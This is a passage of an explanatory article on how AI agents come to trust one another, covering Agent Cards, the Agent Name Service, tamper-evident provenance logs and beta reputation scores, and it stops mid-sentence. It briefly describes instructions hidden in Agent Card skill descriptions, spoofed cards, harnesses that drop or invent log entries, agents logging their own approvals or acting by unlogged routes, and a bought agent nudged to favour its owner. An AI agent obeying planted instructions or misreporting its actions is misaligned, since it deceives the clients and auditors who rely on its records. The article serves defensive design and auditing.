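# Earned and Assumed Trust Between AI Agents: Provenance Records, Reputation and Their Failure Modes

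## What is the difference between assumed trust and earned trust?

Trust between AI agents is the problem of when one piece of software should rely on another that it does not control. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, trace formal work on this problem to the 1990s, when the researcher Marsh represented trust as a quantity that a program could adjust with experience. File-sharing networks and online marketplaces later used reputation scores in practice. Language models have revived the question because agents that run on them can pass tasks, data and payments to one another across company boundaries faster than a person could vet each exchange. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect agents to each other. The researchers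 expect such contacts to become more common.

Assumed trust is reliance that an agent grants another agent because of the other's identity, affiliation, role or own claims, before it has any evidence of the other's conduct. Earned trust is reliance that it grants, widens or withdraws according to a record of observed conduct. For example, a bank assumes trust when it lends to a new customer because of who employs them, whereas a customer who has repaid four earlier loans has earned it.

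Suppose a buyer's agent needs a customer list cleaned, and three unfamiliar agents offer to do it. Agent A has a verified company name but no history. Agent B uses a pseudonym and has a record of 100 jobs, 98 good and 2 bad. Agent C has a record of 20 jobs, 18 good and 2 bad. Choosing A means relying on a name, while choosing B or C means relying on past conduct. The choice between B and C depends partly on how much more weight 100 jobs deserve than 20. No option is clearly right, because if the list leaks, the buyer will know which company to pursue if it chose A but will have nobody to pursue if it chose B.

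### The terms

An AI agent is a program that pursues goals and acts with some independence. Today it is usually a language model with instructions, tools and memory. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is accountable for it. Reid and colleagues use "principal" for the party on whose authority an agent acts, which is usually the operator.

An identity is a stable identifier, such as a domain name or a cryptographic key, plus whatever links it to somebody. A credential is a signed statement about the holder of an identifier, for example that the holder belongs to a certain company or has passed a security audit. Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify that the issuer signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since. How likely the statement is to be true depends on how carefully the issuer checked the facts.

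Trust is a stance one party takes towards another, and trustworthiness is the property that would justify that stance. Reid and colleagues distinguish them because either can occur without the other. For example, Agent A may be excellent at cleaning lists even though the buyer has no grounds for thinking so.

Reputation is a summary of past conduct that others can consult. The provenance records underlying it show which agent did what, with which inputs, when and on whose authority. For example, "98 good, 2 bad" is a reputation, and the hundred entries behind it are provenance records, if they exist in a form the buyer can check. Somebody also had to judge each job as good or bad. Reid and colleagues use "provenance" differently. They write of trust "by provenance" when a company knows an agent directly, typically because it deployed the agent itself. They distinguish this from trust by mediation,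 where a third party vouches for the agent, and trust by inference from the agent's behaviour. Trust by inference comes closest to earned trust, and they warn that it is easy to manipulate.

### A public history and a private threshold

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand work to one another, distinguishes reputation from trust. Reputation is the "public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability". Trust is a private threshold that the delegating agent sets according to the context. An agent with a high reputation can therefore still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task.

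The same paper also defines trust as a "degree of belief" that the other agent can do the task within its explicit limits and in line with what the delegator meant. The two definitions fit together only as parts of one decision, in which the belief is compared with a threshold. The buyer's agent estimates, partly from reputation, how likely the job is to go well, and goes ahead if the estimate meets the threshold for that job.

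The chance of a good job that a buyer should require rises with the harm a bad one would do. Suppose a good job is worth 1 to the buyer, a bad one causes a loss of L, and the chance of a good job is p. The buyer gains on average by going ahead when p is greater than L / (1 + L). If the loss from a botched list is four times the value of a clean one, the threshold is 80 per cent, and both B and C exceed it, taking the raw share of good jobs (98 and 90 per cent) as the estimate. At nineteen times, the threshold is 95 per cent and only B exceeds it. At ninety-nine times, perhaps because the list contains medical details, the threshold is 99 per cent and B falls short too, although its record is the same. The raw share is a crude estimate, and better scoring formulas allow for sample size. A has no share to compute, so its estimate has to come from another source.

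Tomašev and colleagues list features of a task that affect how much trust it requires. One is how easily the delegator can verify the result. A mathematical proof or formally verified code requires almost no trust in whoever produced it, because the delegator can check it directly, whereas open-ended research requires a trusted agent or expensive oversight. Another is whether the delegator can undo the effects, which is possible after an agent drafts an email but not after it sends one. Tasks that involve sensitive data also require more trust.

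Cleaning the customer list carries two risks that require different levels of trust. The buyer can spot-check the merged duplicates and restore the original file if the work is poor, but it cannot take back a copy that the other agent has kept. B's 98 good jobs may be evidence only about the first risk, since a customer who was happy with a clean list would not necessarily have noticed a leak.

The buyer can also give C limited authority. Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, in which agents with little reputation work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, while agents with a strong reputation work with minimal intervention. For example, the buyer's agent could send C two hundred rows with the names removed and check the results.

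### What an identity check establishes

When agents meet, they usually start from self-descriptions. A2A (Agent2Agent), an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025, standardizes these as Agent Cards, which its documentation describes as digital business cards. Each card is a structured text file with the agent's name, provider, network address and skills, which another agent reads to judge whether the first one suits a task. The agent's operator supplies all of this information. A sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, declares a single skill with the description "Say hi." and the example "hi". A skill entry has room for a name, a description, tags, examples and data formats, but it has no figure for how often the agent has delivered.

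Two checks give a client more reason to trust a card. The 2025 specification of A2A advises clients to validate the server's TLS certificate, the kind a web browser checks before it shows a padlock. Operators can also sign the card itself. Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, describes the attacks that make unsigned cards dangerous. An attacker can copy a trusted card and change only the address where work is sent, or hide instructions in a skill description in the hope that the model reading it will follow them. A client that knows which key to expect will detect the changed address. A signature does not protect against a malicious card signed by its own author, so Ghumare advises developers to treat every card as untrusted input. Even when a valid signature shows that a card has not been altered, the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it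 with the work.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) goes further. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, set it out in a draft specification of April 2026. The Linux Foundation announced in June that it intended to launch the service, as Rudra (2026), in *AI Agents Could Get Verified Identities, Courtesy of DNS*, reported. Registration works in steps:

1. An operator applies to a registration authority to register an agent under a domain name.
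2. The authority sets a challenge that only someone in control of the domain can meet, such as placing a given code in the domain's DNS records.
3. The authority obtains one certificate for the domain and another for the specific version of the agent.
4. The authority enters the event in an append-only log, built so that outsiders can detect any later change to an entry.
5. Only then does the operator receive the certificates, along with the DNS records that it has to publish.

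Another agent can later check the certificate, the DNS record and the log entry, or only the certificate if little is at stake.

The draft's motivating example is a payment agent instructed to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker registers a look-alike domain and presents a valid certificate for it. The most common type of certificate proves only that someone controls the domain, so the payment agent cannot tell the impostor from the supplier. But the minimum ANS registration also relies on control of a domain, so it seems the impostor could register too. The draft rewards, but does not require, a certificate whose issuer has examined the organisation or a Legal Entity Identifier (an international reference code for companies), either of which would distinguish the supplier from the impostor.

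The April draft of the Agent Name Service (ANS) standard specifies only the first of three layers, registration, which establishes who an agent is but not whether it is well governed or well behaved. The draft assigns audits and compliance reports to the second layer, and transaction records, settlement rates and disputes to the third. The project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, likewise states that applications still decide what a peer may do. Sine (2026), an executive of GoDaddy, which contributed to the standard, claims more in the commentary *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*. He writes that ANS lets every business verify who operates an agent and whether its software matches the registered version. The April draft supports less than that. It identifies who controls the domain and which version the operator declared, but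 leaves proof of what code is actually running to future work.

In Agent A's case, the buyer can verify that the other party controls a certain key or domain and, with a company-level check, which company it is. But a company with valid certificates can still clean lists badly, and a fraudster can hold a valid certificate for a domain he controls.

### Six bases of trust

An agent can base trust on more than identity and track record. Hu and Rong compared the protocols that appeared in 2025 and sorted their trust mechanisms into six types.

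- Claim is the agent's own description of itself, as on an Agent Card. It is cheap and can cover things that no outsider keeps track of, such as spare capacity today. Nobody has checked it, and a language model may sincerely list abilities that it lacks.
- Brief is Hu and Rong's name for credentials, usually ones that a third party has signed. Strangers can get started quickly on that footing. The credential is only as good as its issuer, it can outlive the good behaviour that it attests, and a certificate for one kind of work may mislead about another.
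- Proof means cryptographic evidence that a computation ran correctly, or an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that a given program is running. The other party needs no history at all. But someone must be able to specify exactly what to prove, the methods are expensive, and an agent can correctly prove that it carried out a harmful policy.
- Stake is a deposit that the agent or its operator forfeits for misbehaviour. It deters parties who mind the loss, provided that someone can establish fault and that cheating pays less than the deposit.
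- Reputation collects feedback from earlier dealings. It reaches matters of quality that resist formal checking. It is slow to build and slow to react, false ratings and fake identities can corrupt it, and a newcomer has none.
- Constraint limits what the agent is able to do, for instance by confining it to a sealed environment or to read-only access. This works whatever the agent is up to, at some cost in usefulness. Hu and Rong regard it as a substitute for trust more than a measure of it.

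Claim and Brief are forms of assumed trust, and Reputation is the clearest form of earned trust. Proof falls between the two because it is evidence of conduct, but only for one act. In the example, A offers a Brief, while B and C offer Reputation. The buyer could also ask any of them for a deposit, or remove the names from the list before sending it.

Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism is enough. They base this on an analysis of each mechanism's assumptions and the attacks that exploit them, not on an experiment. That is decent support for a negative claim, since one serious flaw in each mechanism is enough to establish it, and the flaws are easy to see. For example, a deposit is useless until somebody detects the misbehaviour, and a reputation needs a lasting identity. Hu and Rong recommend requiring Proof and Stake for high-impact actions, with credentials for finding partners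 and reputation as an additional signal. This is a design judgement, and their comparison doesn't measure whether this combination works better than others.

They find that A2A relies mainly on Claim and Constraint, with some credentials at the network-connection level. This is workable among companies that already know each other, because an administrator can keep a list of approved partners. Among strangers, it relies heavily on what agents declare about themselves.

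The two proposals disagree about how much a good reputation should allow an agent to do. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents of high standing operate with little intervention. Hu and Rong would let reputation affect an agent's ranking and how often someone double-checks its output, but would never let it switch off a core safeguard. The proposals differ less in fields such as healthcare, where Tomašev and colleagues also want narrow, temporary permissions and, when appropriate, human approval. For something like a customer list, B's 98 good jobs might earn it the full file under Tomašev and colleagues' scheme but would not under Hu and Rong's.

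### A difference of degree

Earned trust requires a lasting identity. B's hundred jobs matter to the buyer only if the agent making the offer is the one that did them, so B needs a key or name that persists, and the buyer's agent has to check that B holds it. A pseudonym is enough. The ANS draft attaches the record to the domain name, so the record carries over from one version of the agent to the next, though whether it should after a change of model is a separate question. With a Legal Entity Identifier, a scoring service could also pool the records of all the agents that one organisation runs. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent with no lasting identity can cheat and then present itself as a different agent next time.

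Relying on a record also requires some assumed trust. The buyer's agent saw none of B's hundred jobs, so it has to trust whoever rated them and whoever kept the tally, and it may know those parties only by name. Credentials, in turn, can contain history. Tomašev and colleagues describe a design in which a reputation is a portfolio of signed credentials that other agents issue for particular skills, which leaves little difference between a credential and a record.

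Identity can itself be good evidence when it leads to an operator who has something to lose. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability, which keep human workers in check, don't restrain an agent whose identity is transient. They do restrain a company. Hu and Rong insist that a verifiable identity is not the same as trustworthiness, but they still want agents in high-stakes work bound to legal entities or to pseudonyms that permit recourse, so that an injured party can trace the fault and seek a remedy. A's company name is thus a reason to expect some care even on the first job. That reason is strong if the company is an established firm with assets and customers and very weak if it is a shell set up last week, though both names would pass the same verification.

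A record of conduct is also slow to reveal some changes. Sine imagines a company that uses an AI agent to evaluate suppliers. One of the suppliers buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it towards recommending the supplier's own products. The agent's history still looks excellent, and the company may see nothing wrong in any single recommendation. If the company learned that the agent had changed owners, it would be on guard at once.

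The buyer's choice depends largely on whether the names can be removed from the list first. If they can, and a spot check is easy, B's record probably makes it the better choice. If the names have to stay in, the buyer may do better with A, under a contract with the company and starting with a small batch.

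## What can a provenance record show about an agent's work?

Agent B's score of 98 good jobs out of 100 is only as reliable as the entries behind it. If B's operator writes those entries and can rewrite them, the score is another self-description, like the skills listed on an Agent Card. Cryptographic techniques from the 1990s make such rewriting detectable, and several research groups have recently adapted them to AI agents.

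### How a log becomes hard to rewrite

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for an entry. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits both the entry and the key.

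With these two tools, a record takes shape as follows:

1. A recorder sits between the agent and its tools. For each action, it logs which agent acted, what inputs it used, what it did, what came out and who authorised it.
2. The recorder signs the entry.
3. The entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If somebody later alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the copy inside entry 41.
4. The recorder groups entries into batches and computes one hash for each batch. The usual method, a Merkle tree, hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. To prove that an entry belongs to a batch of a thousand, the operator needs to supply only about ten intermediate hashes.
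5. The recorder publishes the batch hash in a place where the operator cannot change it, such as a public log or a blockchain. Engineers call this anchoring.

Without the last step, an operator could alter entry 40 and simply recompute every later hash.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype along these lines, although the prototype signs only what it publishes for each batch. Each entry records the action the model proposed, the verdict of any automatic safety rule, any human approval, the command that actually ran and its effects. It also lists the documents the agent drew on, the versions of its software, and which agent delegated the task and with what authority. The researchers left out the model's written reasoning, partly because it raises privacy concerns and partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

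They then tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contains that entry's hash, but the batch hashes exposed them. Only the published hash exposed a fork, where an operator keeps two consistent histories and shows a different one to each party. These results follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

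Records can be anchored without a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits. Two companies that have agreed on an auditor in advance may do better with a shared public log or a timestamping service. A blockchain is useful mainly when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral record-keeper, which will often be true of agents that haven't dealt with each other before.

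### Tracing a wrong figure

To trace a fault across several agents, their records have to refer to one another in a common vocabulary. The standard one is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium. *PROV-DM* (2013) defines it formally, and the *PROV Model Primer* (2013) introduces its basic terms. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a chart. An activity is something that happens, using existing entities and generating new ones. An agent is a person, organisation, program or anything else with some responsibility for an activity. Agents can act on behalf of other agents, so the links can lead from a program to the company that operates it. In the primer's example, a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart follows these links back to the original dataset, the man who compiled the chart and his employer.

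The same method works for AI agents. Suppose a construction company pays a writing agent for a cost report, which puts the price of 50 tonnes of steel at $45,000. The company happens to know that the supplier now charges $1,080 a tonne, so the figure should be $54,000. Three agents with different operators worked on the report, all on 9 June, and left these linked entries:

| Activity | Agent | Used | Generated |
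|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the price | Fetcher | The calculator's request for today's price; a saved copy of the supplier's price list, dated 3 March | Price of $900 a tonne |
| Calculate the cost | Calculator | Price of $900 a tonne; quantity of 50 tonnes | Cost of $45,000 |
| Write the report | Writer | Cost of $45,000 | The report |

The company works backwards from the wrong figure. The writer copied the calculator's result correctly, and the calculator multiplied correctly. The fetcher was asked for that day's price but answered from a three-month-old copy, so it is at fault. Without the entries, the company would probably have given the writer a bad rating, since the company dealt only with the writer, and the fetcher's reputation would have stayed intact.

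Who is to blame depends on details that a sparser log would have left out. If the calculator had asked for a price without specifying a date, it would deserve much of the blame. If the fetcher had passed on the date of the list and the calculator had ignored it, the two would share the blame.

Some of an agent's work has to be inferred even from a detailed log. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents' records, sorts the links in a record by how they were established. Software can log directly that the calculator used the $900 price. The claim that the report would have been right with a fresh price is a judgement about cause, and one way to test it is to replay the job with the corrected price. A multiplication is easy to replay, but a language model may give a different answer on a second run for reasons unrelated to the correction.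 The weakest links are those that an agent declares itself, because a model can cite a passage it never used. To make an agent auditable, Wang and colleagues would therefore spend the budget on the ability to replay runs and on human checking of claims rather than on finer logs.

### Four claims a record can support

A buyer who receives a valid record may read more into it than the techniques behind it justify.

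| Claim | Technique that supports it | What the buyer must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the entry | Hash chain with a published hash | The operator published the hash before any tampering took place |
| This key signed the entry | Digital signature | Only the rightful owner has the key |
| This program ran on this input | Attestation by hardware, or a cryptographic proof of the computation | The hardware or the proof system is sound, and the program suits the job |
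| The content is true | None of these | Evidence from outside the record supports it |

The third claim matters because an operator could advertise one model and run a cheaper one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes two remedies. Some processors have a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, that can attest that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. The operator can instead supply a mathematical proof of the same thing. Checking the proof typically takes far less work than repeating the computation.

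In the steel example, the first three claims could all be true and the figure would still be wrong. The fetcher's entry is unaltered and signed with the fetcher's key, and the fetcher's program ran as its developer wrote it, including its use of saved copies. Allen and colleagues describe oracles, components that fetch outside data and prove which website it came from. An oracle could have shown that a price came from the supplier's live page, but not that the page was correct. If the supplier had posted the wrong price, all three agents would have accurately recorded a false input, and none of them would be to blame. The company would again be relying on assumed trust, this time based on the supplier's name.

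A proof of computation has the same limit when the program is a language model. It can establish that a particular model wrote a sentence in response to a particular prompt, but not that the sentence is true.

### How a valid record can mislead

A log can pass every check and still be missing events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a firm's email agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log. The log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments sent outside the firm, but the firm's mail gateway, which handles all outgoing email, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account.

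Zhao and colleagues prove that when the audited party writes all the records, no check of the log alone can establish that every action followed the rules. Whatever log the party hands over, it could also have done something forbidden and left that out, and the log would look the same. Showing that an agent broke a rule is easier, since one well-documented violation is enough.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a coding agent's harness, the software that calls tools for the model and writes the log. The harness kept a hash chain over its own log. They made it omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28. They also found gaps they had not planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of its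 logs lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason.

Reading such logs carefully doesn't reliably reveal whether they have been altered. Dai and colleagues gave three language models a mixture of intact logs and logs with one careful alteration. One model flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs and 5 per cent of the intact ones. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered logs, but also 42 per cent of the intact ones. A human panel did worse than any of the models, flagging 37 per cent of the altered logs and 10 per cent of the intact ones. The models correctly named the fault that the coding agent had been working on in 74 to 91 per cent of runs. An agent may therefore learn a lot from another agent's log and still not notice that it is false.

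Comparing the harness's log with a second log worked much better. The researchers' test environment kept its own record of what passed between the harness and the model. On one set of runs, with the rules for comparison fixed in advance, this method exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 intact logs. But the researchers controlled the whole environment, and in practice someone independent of the operator would have to keep the second log. When two companies deal with each other, the client's own log can show what the client ordered and received, but not what the other agent did in between.

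Agent B could also leave failed jobs out of its history. The buyer would discover this only from records that B's clients or a marketplace had kept. A rating with no transaction record to support it is even weaker evidence.

Someone who steals a key can produce signatures that look exactly like the owner's. The thief can add false entries and rewrite any that the recorder has not yet anchored, but cannot change anchored ones. If an agent performs one action a second and the recorder anchors every 100 actions, the thief can rewrite up to 100 seconds of history. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that nobody can trust what the recorder writes after an attacker takes over its machine.

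Entries about authority need care because agents often log their own approvals. In another case that Zhao and colleagues constructed, the agent's chat window records that an employee confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one. The firm's policy required a permission that named the recipient and the attachment, so the email broke the policy. A permission from a separate server is better evidence than a click logged by the agent, although neither shows what the employee understood.

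### What current systems lack

A June 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues covers 71 works and identifies three gaps. Few systems combine detailed records with several uses of them, such as checking claims, tracing faults and blocking unsafe actions. None of the 25 entries in the survey's benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain, from evidence and tool outputs through memory to the final answer and the repair of errors. The systems' published descriptions also do not establish that their logs are tamper-evident or attested. Whoever runs the agent could edit the log afterwards, which is acceptable when developers debug their own software but not when a stranger has to rely on the log.

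The researchers collected these works by following citations from fifteen starting points, so they may have missed better systems, and the Flight Recorder prototype appeared only in September. But Dai and colleagues reached a similar result by having a language model inspect the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. Neither that model nor one from another vendor found a framework that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

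The missing benchmark will be hard to build, because testing whether a log is complete requires knowing what it left out. Wang and colleagues suggest running agents in a controlled setting that records everything and scoring the ordinary log against the full one. They also want researchers to publish runs that others can replay, with the links between steps labelled.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, March 2026), a proposal from Google researchers, describes what a fuller infrastructure might contain. Agents would carry verifiable credentials with details such as their owner, model version and main training data. Signed provenance chains would show who made a piece of content, with what technology, and whether the user had authorised it. When one agent queried another, a standard, unalterable log would store the exact query, its purpose and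 the asking agent's credentials. The answering agent would sign its reply and summarise the sources it had used and how it had weighted them. If two trustworthy agents gave conflicting answers, a third could examine both logs and rule on the conflict, and its analysis would also be recorded.

This would have helped the construction company, as long as the fetcher logged the date of its price list. The summaries are the weak point because each one is an agent's own account of its work. The agent that settles disputes would also need an independent record, since language models are poor at noticing false logs. Marchal and colleagues do not test the scheme and acknowledge that it would be hard to run at scale.

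The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically. According to Zhao and colleagues, this requirement applies from December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from August 2028 for certain regulated products. The Act does not prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering or specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent.

### What a record costs

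Storage is the smallest expense. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built used about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. With this recorder, 100,000 events fill about 51 megabytes. Anchoring them in batches of 100, by publishing a hash of each batch, would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The test events were artificial and small, however, and an operator must also keep the underlying documents and replies, because without them the published hash proves only that a log once existed.

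Confidentiality is a harder problem, because B's hundred jobs involved other clients' customer lists, and those clients are unlikely to let B show the entries to the next buyer. A partial solution is to publish only hashes, encrypt the contents and give each entry its own key. B could then disclose three entries out of a thousand without revealing the rest. This works as long as B chooses what to disclose, but a court that obtained the key to a whole batch could read everything in it. Selective disclosure also lets an operator hold back entries that a buyer would want to check. Even the details of who did what for whom can be sensitive, and Marchal and colleagues warn that others could exploit these details for surveillance.

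Trade secrets raise the same difficulty for companies that have never dealt with each other. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure, which launched in November 2026 with £2.4 million from the UK's research agency ARIA, gives the example of a supplier whose agent claims low emissions and sound finances. The supporting records are confidential. The centre hopes to let the supplier prove such claims without revealing the data, by combining attestations of where the data came from with proofs that reveal nothing beyond the claim. It presents this as a hypothesis to test. Even if this works, the buyer will still have to trust the meters and accounts that produced the data.

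B could more easily ask each client to sign a short statement that it ordered a job and accepted the result. The statements would not expose anyone's customer list, and B could not forge them without the clients' keys. However, the next buyer could not tell from them whether B had kept copies.

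## How does a history of past work become a decision to trust?

Even if the three agents' records are genuine and complete, the buyer's agent still has to decide whether a record of "98 good, 2 bad" is enough to trust an agent. It needs an estimate of how likely the next job is to go well, and a minimum likelihood it will accept. The raw share of good jobs is a poor estimate when the record is short. An agent with one good job and no bad ones has a share of 100 per cent, higher than B's 98, and the share can't be calculated for an agent with no jobs.

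### From counts to a probability

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a remedy that many later systems adopted. They assume that an agent has some fixed but unknown chance p of doing any job well, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the true value is p, the chance of a particular run of r good and s bad outcomes is p^r × (1 − p)^s. Once the buyer has seen that run, each value of p is plausible in proportion to this expression, which traces a curve called a beta distribution. The average of p under the curve is the estimated chance that the next job goes well:

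score = ∫ p^(r+1) (1 − p)^s dp ÷ ∫ p^r (1 − p)^s dp = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The second step uses the standard result that the integral of p^a (1 − p)^b is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, and nearly everything then cancels. The formula gives the share of good jobs after adding one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad job to every record. Seven good jobs and one bad give 8/10, or 0.8.

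The score alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), a trust model for software agents that uses the same curve, therefore adds a measure of confidence, which is the probability that the true p lies within a chosen margin of the score. With a margin of 0.05, the confidence values for the three agents are as follows.

| Agent | Good | Bad | Score | Confidence |
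|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 10% |
| B | 98 | 2 | 99/102 = 0.97 | 99% |
| C | 18 | 2 | 19/22 = 0.86 | 51% |

A's score of 0.50 reflects how little the buyer knows about A. An agent with 50 good jobs and 50 bad ones also scores 0.50, but the buyer knows that agent is unreliable.

Assumed trust enters the calculation through the choice of starting assumption. Teacy and colleagues allow an agent to start from other information while it has few observations. Suppose the buyer knows that nine in ten newcomers with a verified company name do their first job well. It could then start every such agent with nine imaginary good jobs and one bad one, which would raise A from 0.50 to 0.90. The same start would raise B only from 0.971 to 0.973, because a hundred real jobs outweigh ten imaginary ones.

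### Old outcomes

An agent that did well last year may do badly now, so Jøsang and Ismail discount older outcomes with a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. Each time an outcome arrives, the system multiplies the old totals of good and bad jobs by the factor and adds the new outcome. With a factor of 0.9, the latest job counts in full, the one before it counts as 0.9, and the one before that as 0.81.

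Suppose an agent does 100 jobs well and then fails the next ten. If old jobs keep their full weight, its score is 101/112, or just above 0.90. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score falls to 0.37.

Reacting this quickly limits how high a score can go. With a factor of 0.9, the remembered total can never exceed ten jobs, so even a flawless agent can't score above 11/12, or about 0.92, however long it works. A buyer who requires 0.95 could never hire anyone. To let a perfect agent reach 0.99, the factor has to be about 0.99, and then a run of failures takes much longer to show. When the stakes are high, buyers need scores that can rise that far and still drop quickly after failures, and this formula can't do both.

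Forgetting also makes the order of jobs matter. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, B scores 0.92 if its two failures were its first two jobs and 0.76 if they were its last two. The buyer therefore needs the dated entries, because a summary such as "98 good, 2 bad" leaves out the order.

### The threshold

The buyer's earlier threshold of L / (1 + L), where L is the loss from a bad job, assumed that a good job was worth 1. If a good job is worth G, delegating pays on average when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to

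p > L / (G + L)

If the buyer gains 10 from a clean list and loses 90 from a botched one, the threshold for trusting an agent is a 0.90 estimated chance of a good job. B passes but C does not, although C's raw share of good jobs is exactly 90 per cent. On average, the buyer would gain about 7 per job with B, but lose about 4 with C and 40 with A. C would need nine more good jobs in a row to pass.

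This rule uses only the average. A newcomer with nine good jobs and no bad ones scores 10/11, or 0.91, and passes with far less evidence than B has. That is reasonable for a buyer who places many small orders and can absorb some losses. A buyer who would be ruined by one failure should set L much higher than the invoice amount, or require a minimum confidence as well as a minimum score.

For very small jobs, the calculation may not be worth making. Tomašev and colleagues point out that negotiation, contracts and checking all add overhead. They would have agents skip these steps and just do the job when it falls below some level of importance.

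### When the next job is different

The beta score assumes that p is the same for every job, which a buyer with a large job should doubt. Suppose 96 of B's jobs were short lists, all cleaned well, and four were very long ones, of which B botched two. Its overall score is still 0.97. Its score for short lists is 97/98, or 0.99, but for long ones it is 3/6, or 0.50, the same as for an agent with no history.

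Success at small jobs may not carry over to larger ones, which can be harder and more tempting to abuse. An agent that has nothing to gain from stealing a short list may gain a lot from stealing a long one. Tomašev and colleagues also note that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks.

As a partial fix, Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting each outcome by the value of the transaction, so a $1,000 job could count as much as a hundred $10 jobs. This keeps trivial jobs from dominating the record, but it still produces one number for work of every size and kind.

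Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, instead propose keeping a separate record, called a reputation card, for each type of task. In their example, a marketplace needs a security audit of financial software that controls $10 million. One agent has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate. The other has done 50 debugging tasks at 88 per cent and 30 expert-reviewed security audits at 85 per cent.

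Separating jobs by type changes which agent scores higher. Under the beta formula, which Chishti and colleagues do not use, the first agent scores 0.92 across all jobs and the second scores 0.86. On security audits alone, the second scores about 0.83, and the first, which has never done one, scores 0.50.

Each card also records how the work was checked. Chishti and colleagues rank automatic scanning of code below running tests, and tests below review by an expert who is trying to break the result. If the first agent had completed ten audits but only automatic scanners had checked them, the marketplace would still prefer the second agent, or would demand a larger deposit from the first. The ranking has no numerical weights, so nobody can yet calculate how many scanner results equal one expert review. Chishti and colleagues present a design without an experiment, and they list this measurement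 as an open problem.

Separate cards also leave less evidence for each type of job. If B's hundred jobs fall into ten types, it has about ten of each, and even ten successes out of ten score only 0.92. Chishti and colleagues would ignore the debugging record when the job is an audit. That seems too strict, because 500 completed tasks are at least some evidence that an agent follows instructions and finishes what it starts. A buyer could use the wider record to set the starting score, give it the weight of perhaps a handful of imaginary jobs, and then update the score with the agent's audit results.

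### Reports from others

The buyer has never hired B or C, so both records consist of other clients' reports. The simplest way to combine reports is to add up the good jobs and the bad ones. According to Teacy and colleagues, these totals are as good as first-hand experience only if the agent behaves the same way towards every client, and the raters report truthfully and agree on what counts as a good job. Each condition can easily fail. An agent may take more care over a large client than a small one, and a rater may praise a partner or run down a competitor.

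Two other models draw on a wider range of evidence. REGRET, which Jordi Sabater and Carles Sierra published in 2001, combines an agent's own experience with reports from others and the reputation of the other agent's group. FIRE, which Dong Huynh, Nicholas Jennings and Nigel Shadbolt described in 2006, uses four sources: direct experience, witness reports, rules about roles (for example, that agents with the same owner tend to behave alike), and references that the agent being judged collects from past clients and presents. The signed client statements that B could gather are references of this kind. Group reputation and role rules reintroduce assumed trust, and they are most useful when there is little other evidence.

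Asking other agents for reports takes effort, so Teacy and colleagues have an agent do it only when its confidence is below a set minimum. If the buyer had hired B a hundred times, other agents' reports would add almost nothing and might mislead. After twenty jobs with C, the buyer's confidence would be 51 per cent, and the reports would be worth having.

Jøsang and Ismail discount a report according to the rater's own reputation. Suppose a rater with a record of eight good jobs and two bad ones reports that C did ten jobs well. Under their formula, this report adds only 2.5 good jobs to C's record. The same report adds 9.9 if the rater has a thousand good jobs and no bad ones, and nothing if the rater has no record. The formula treats doing good work and giving honest reports as the same quality, which is a weakness because a very capable list-cleaning agent may have the strongest motive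 to lie about its rivals.

TRAVOS avoids this by judging raters on the accuracy of their past reports:

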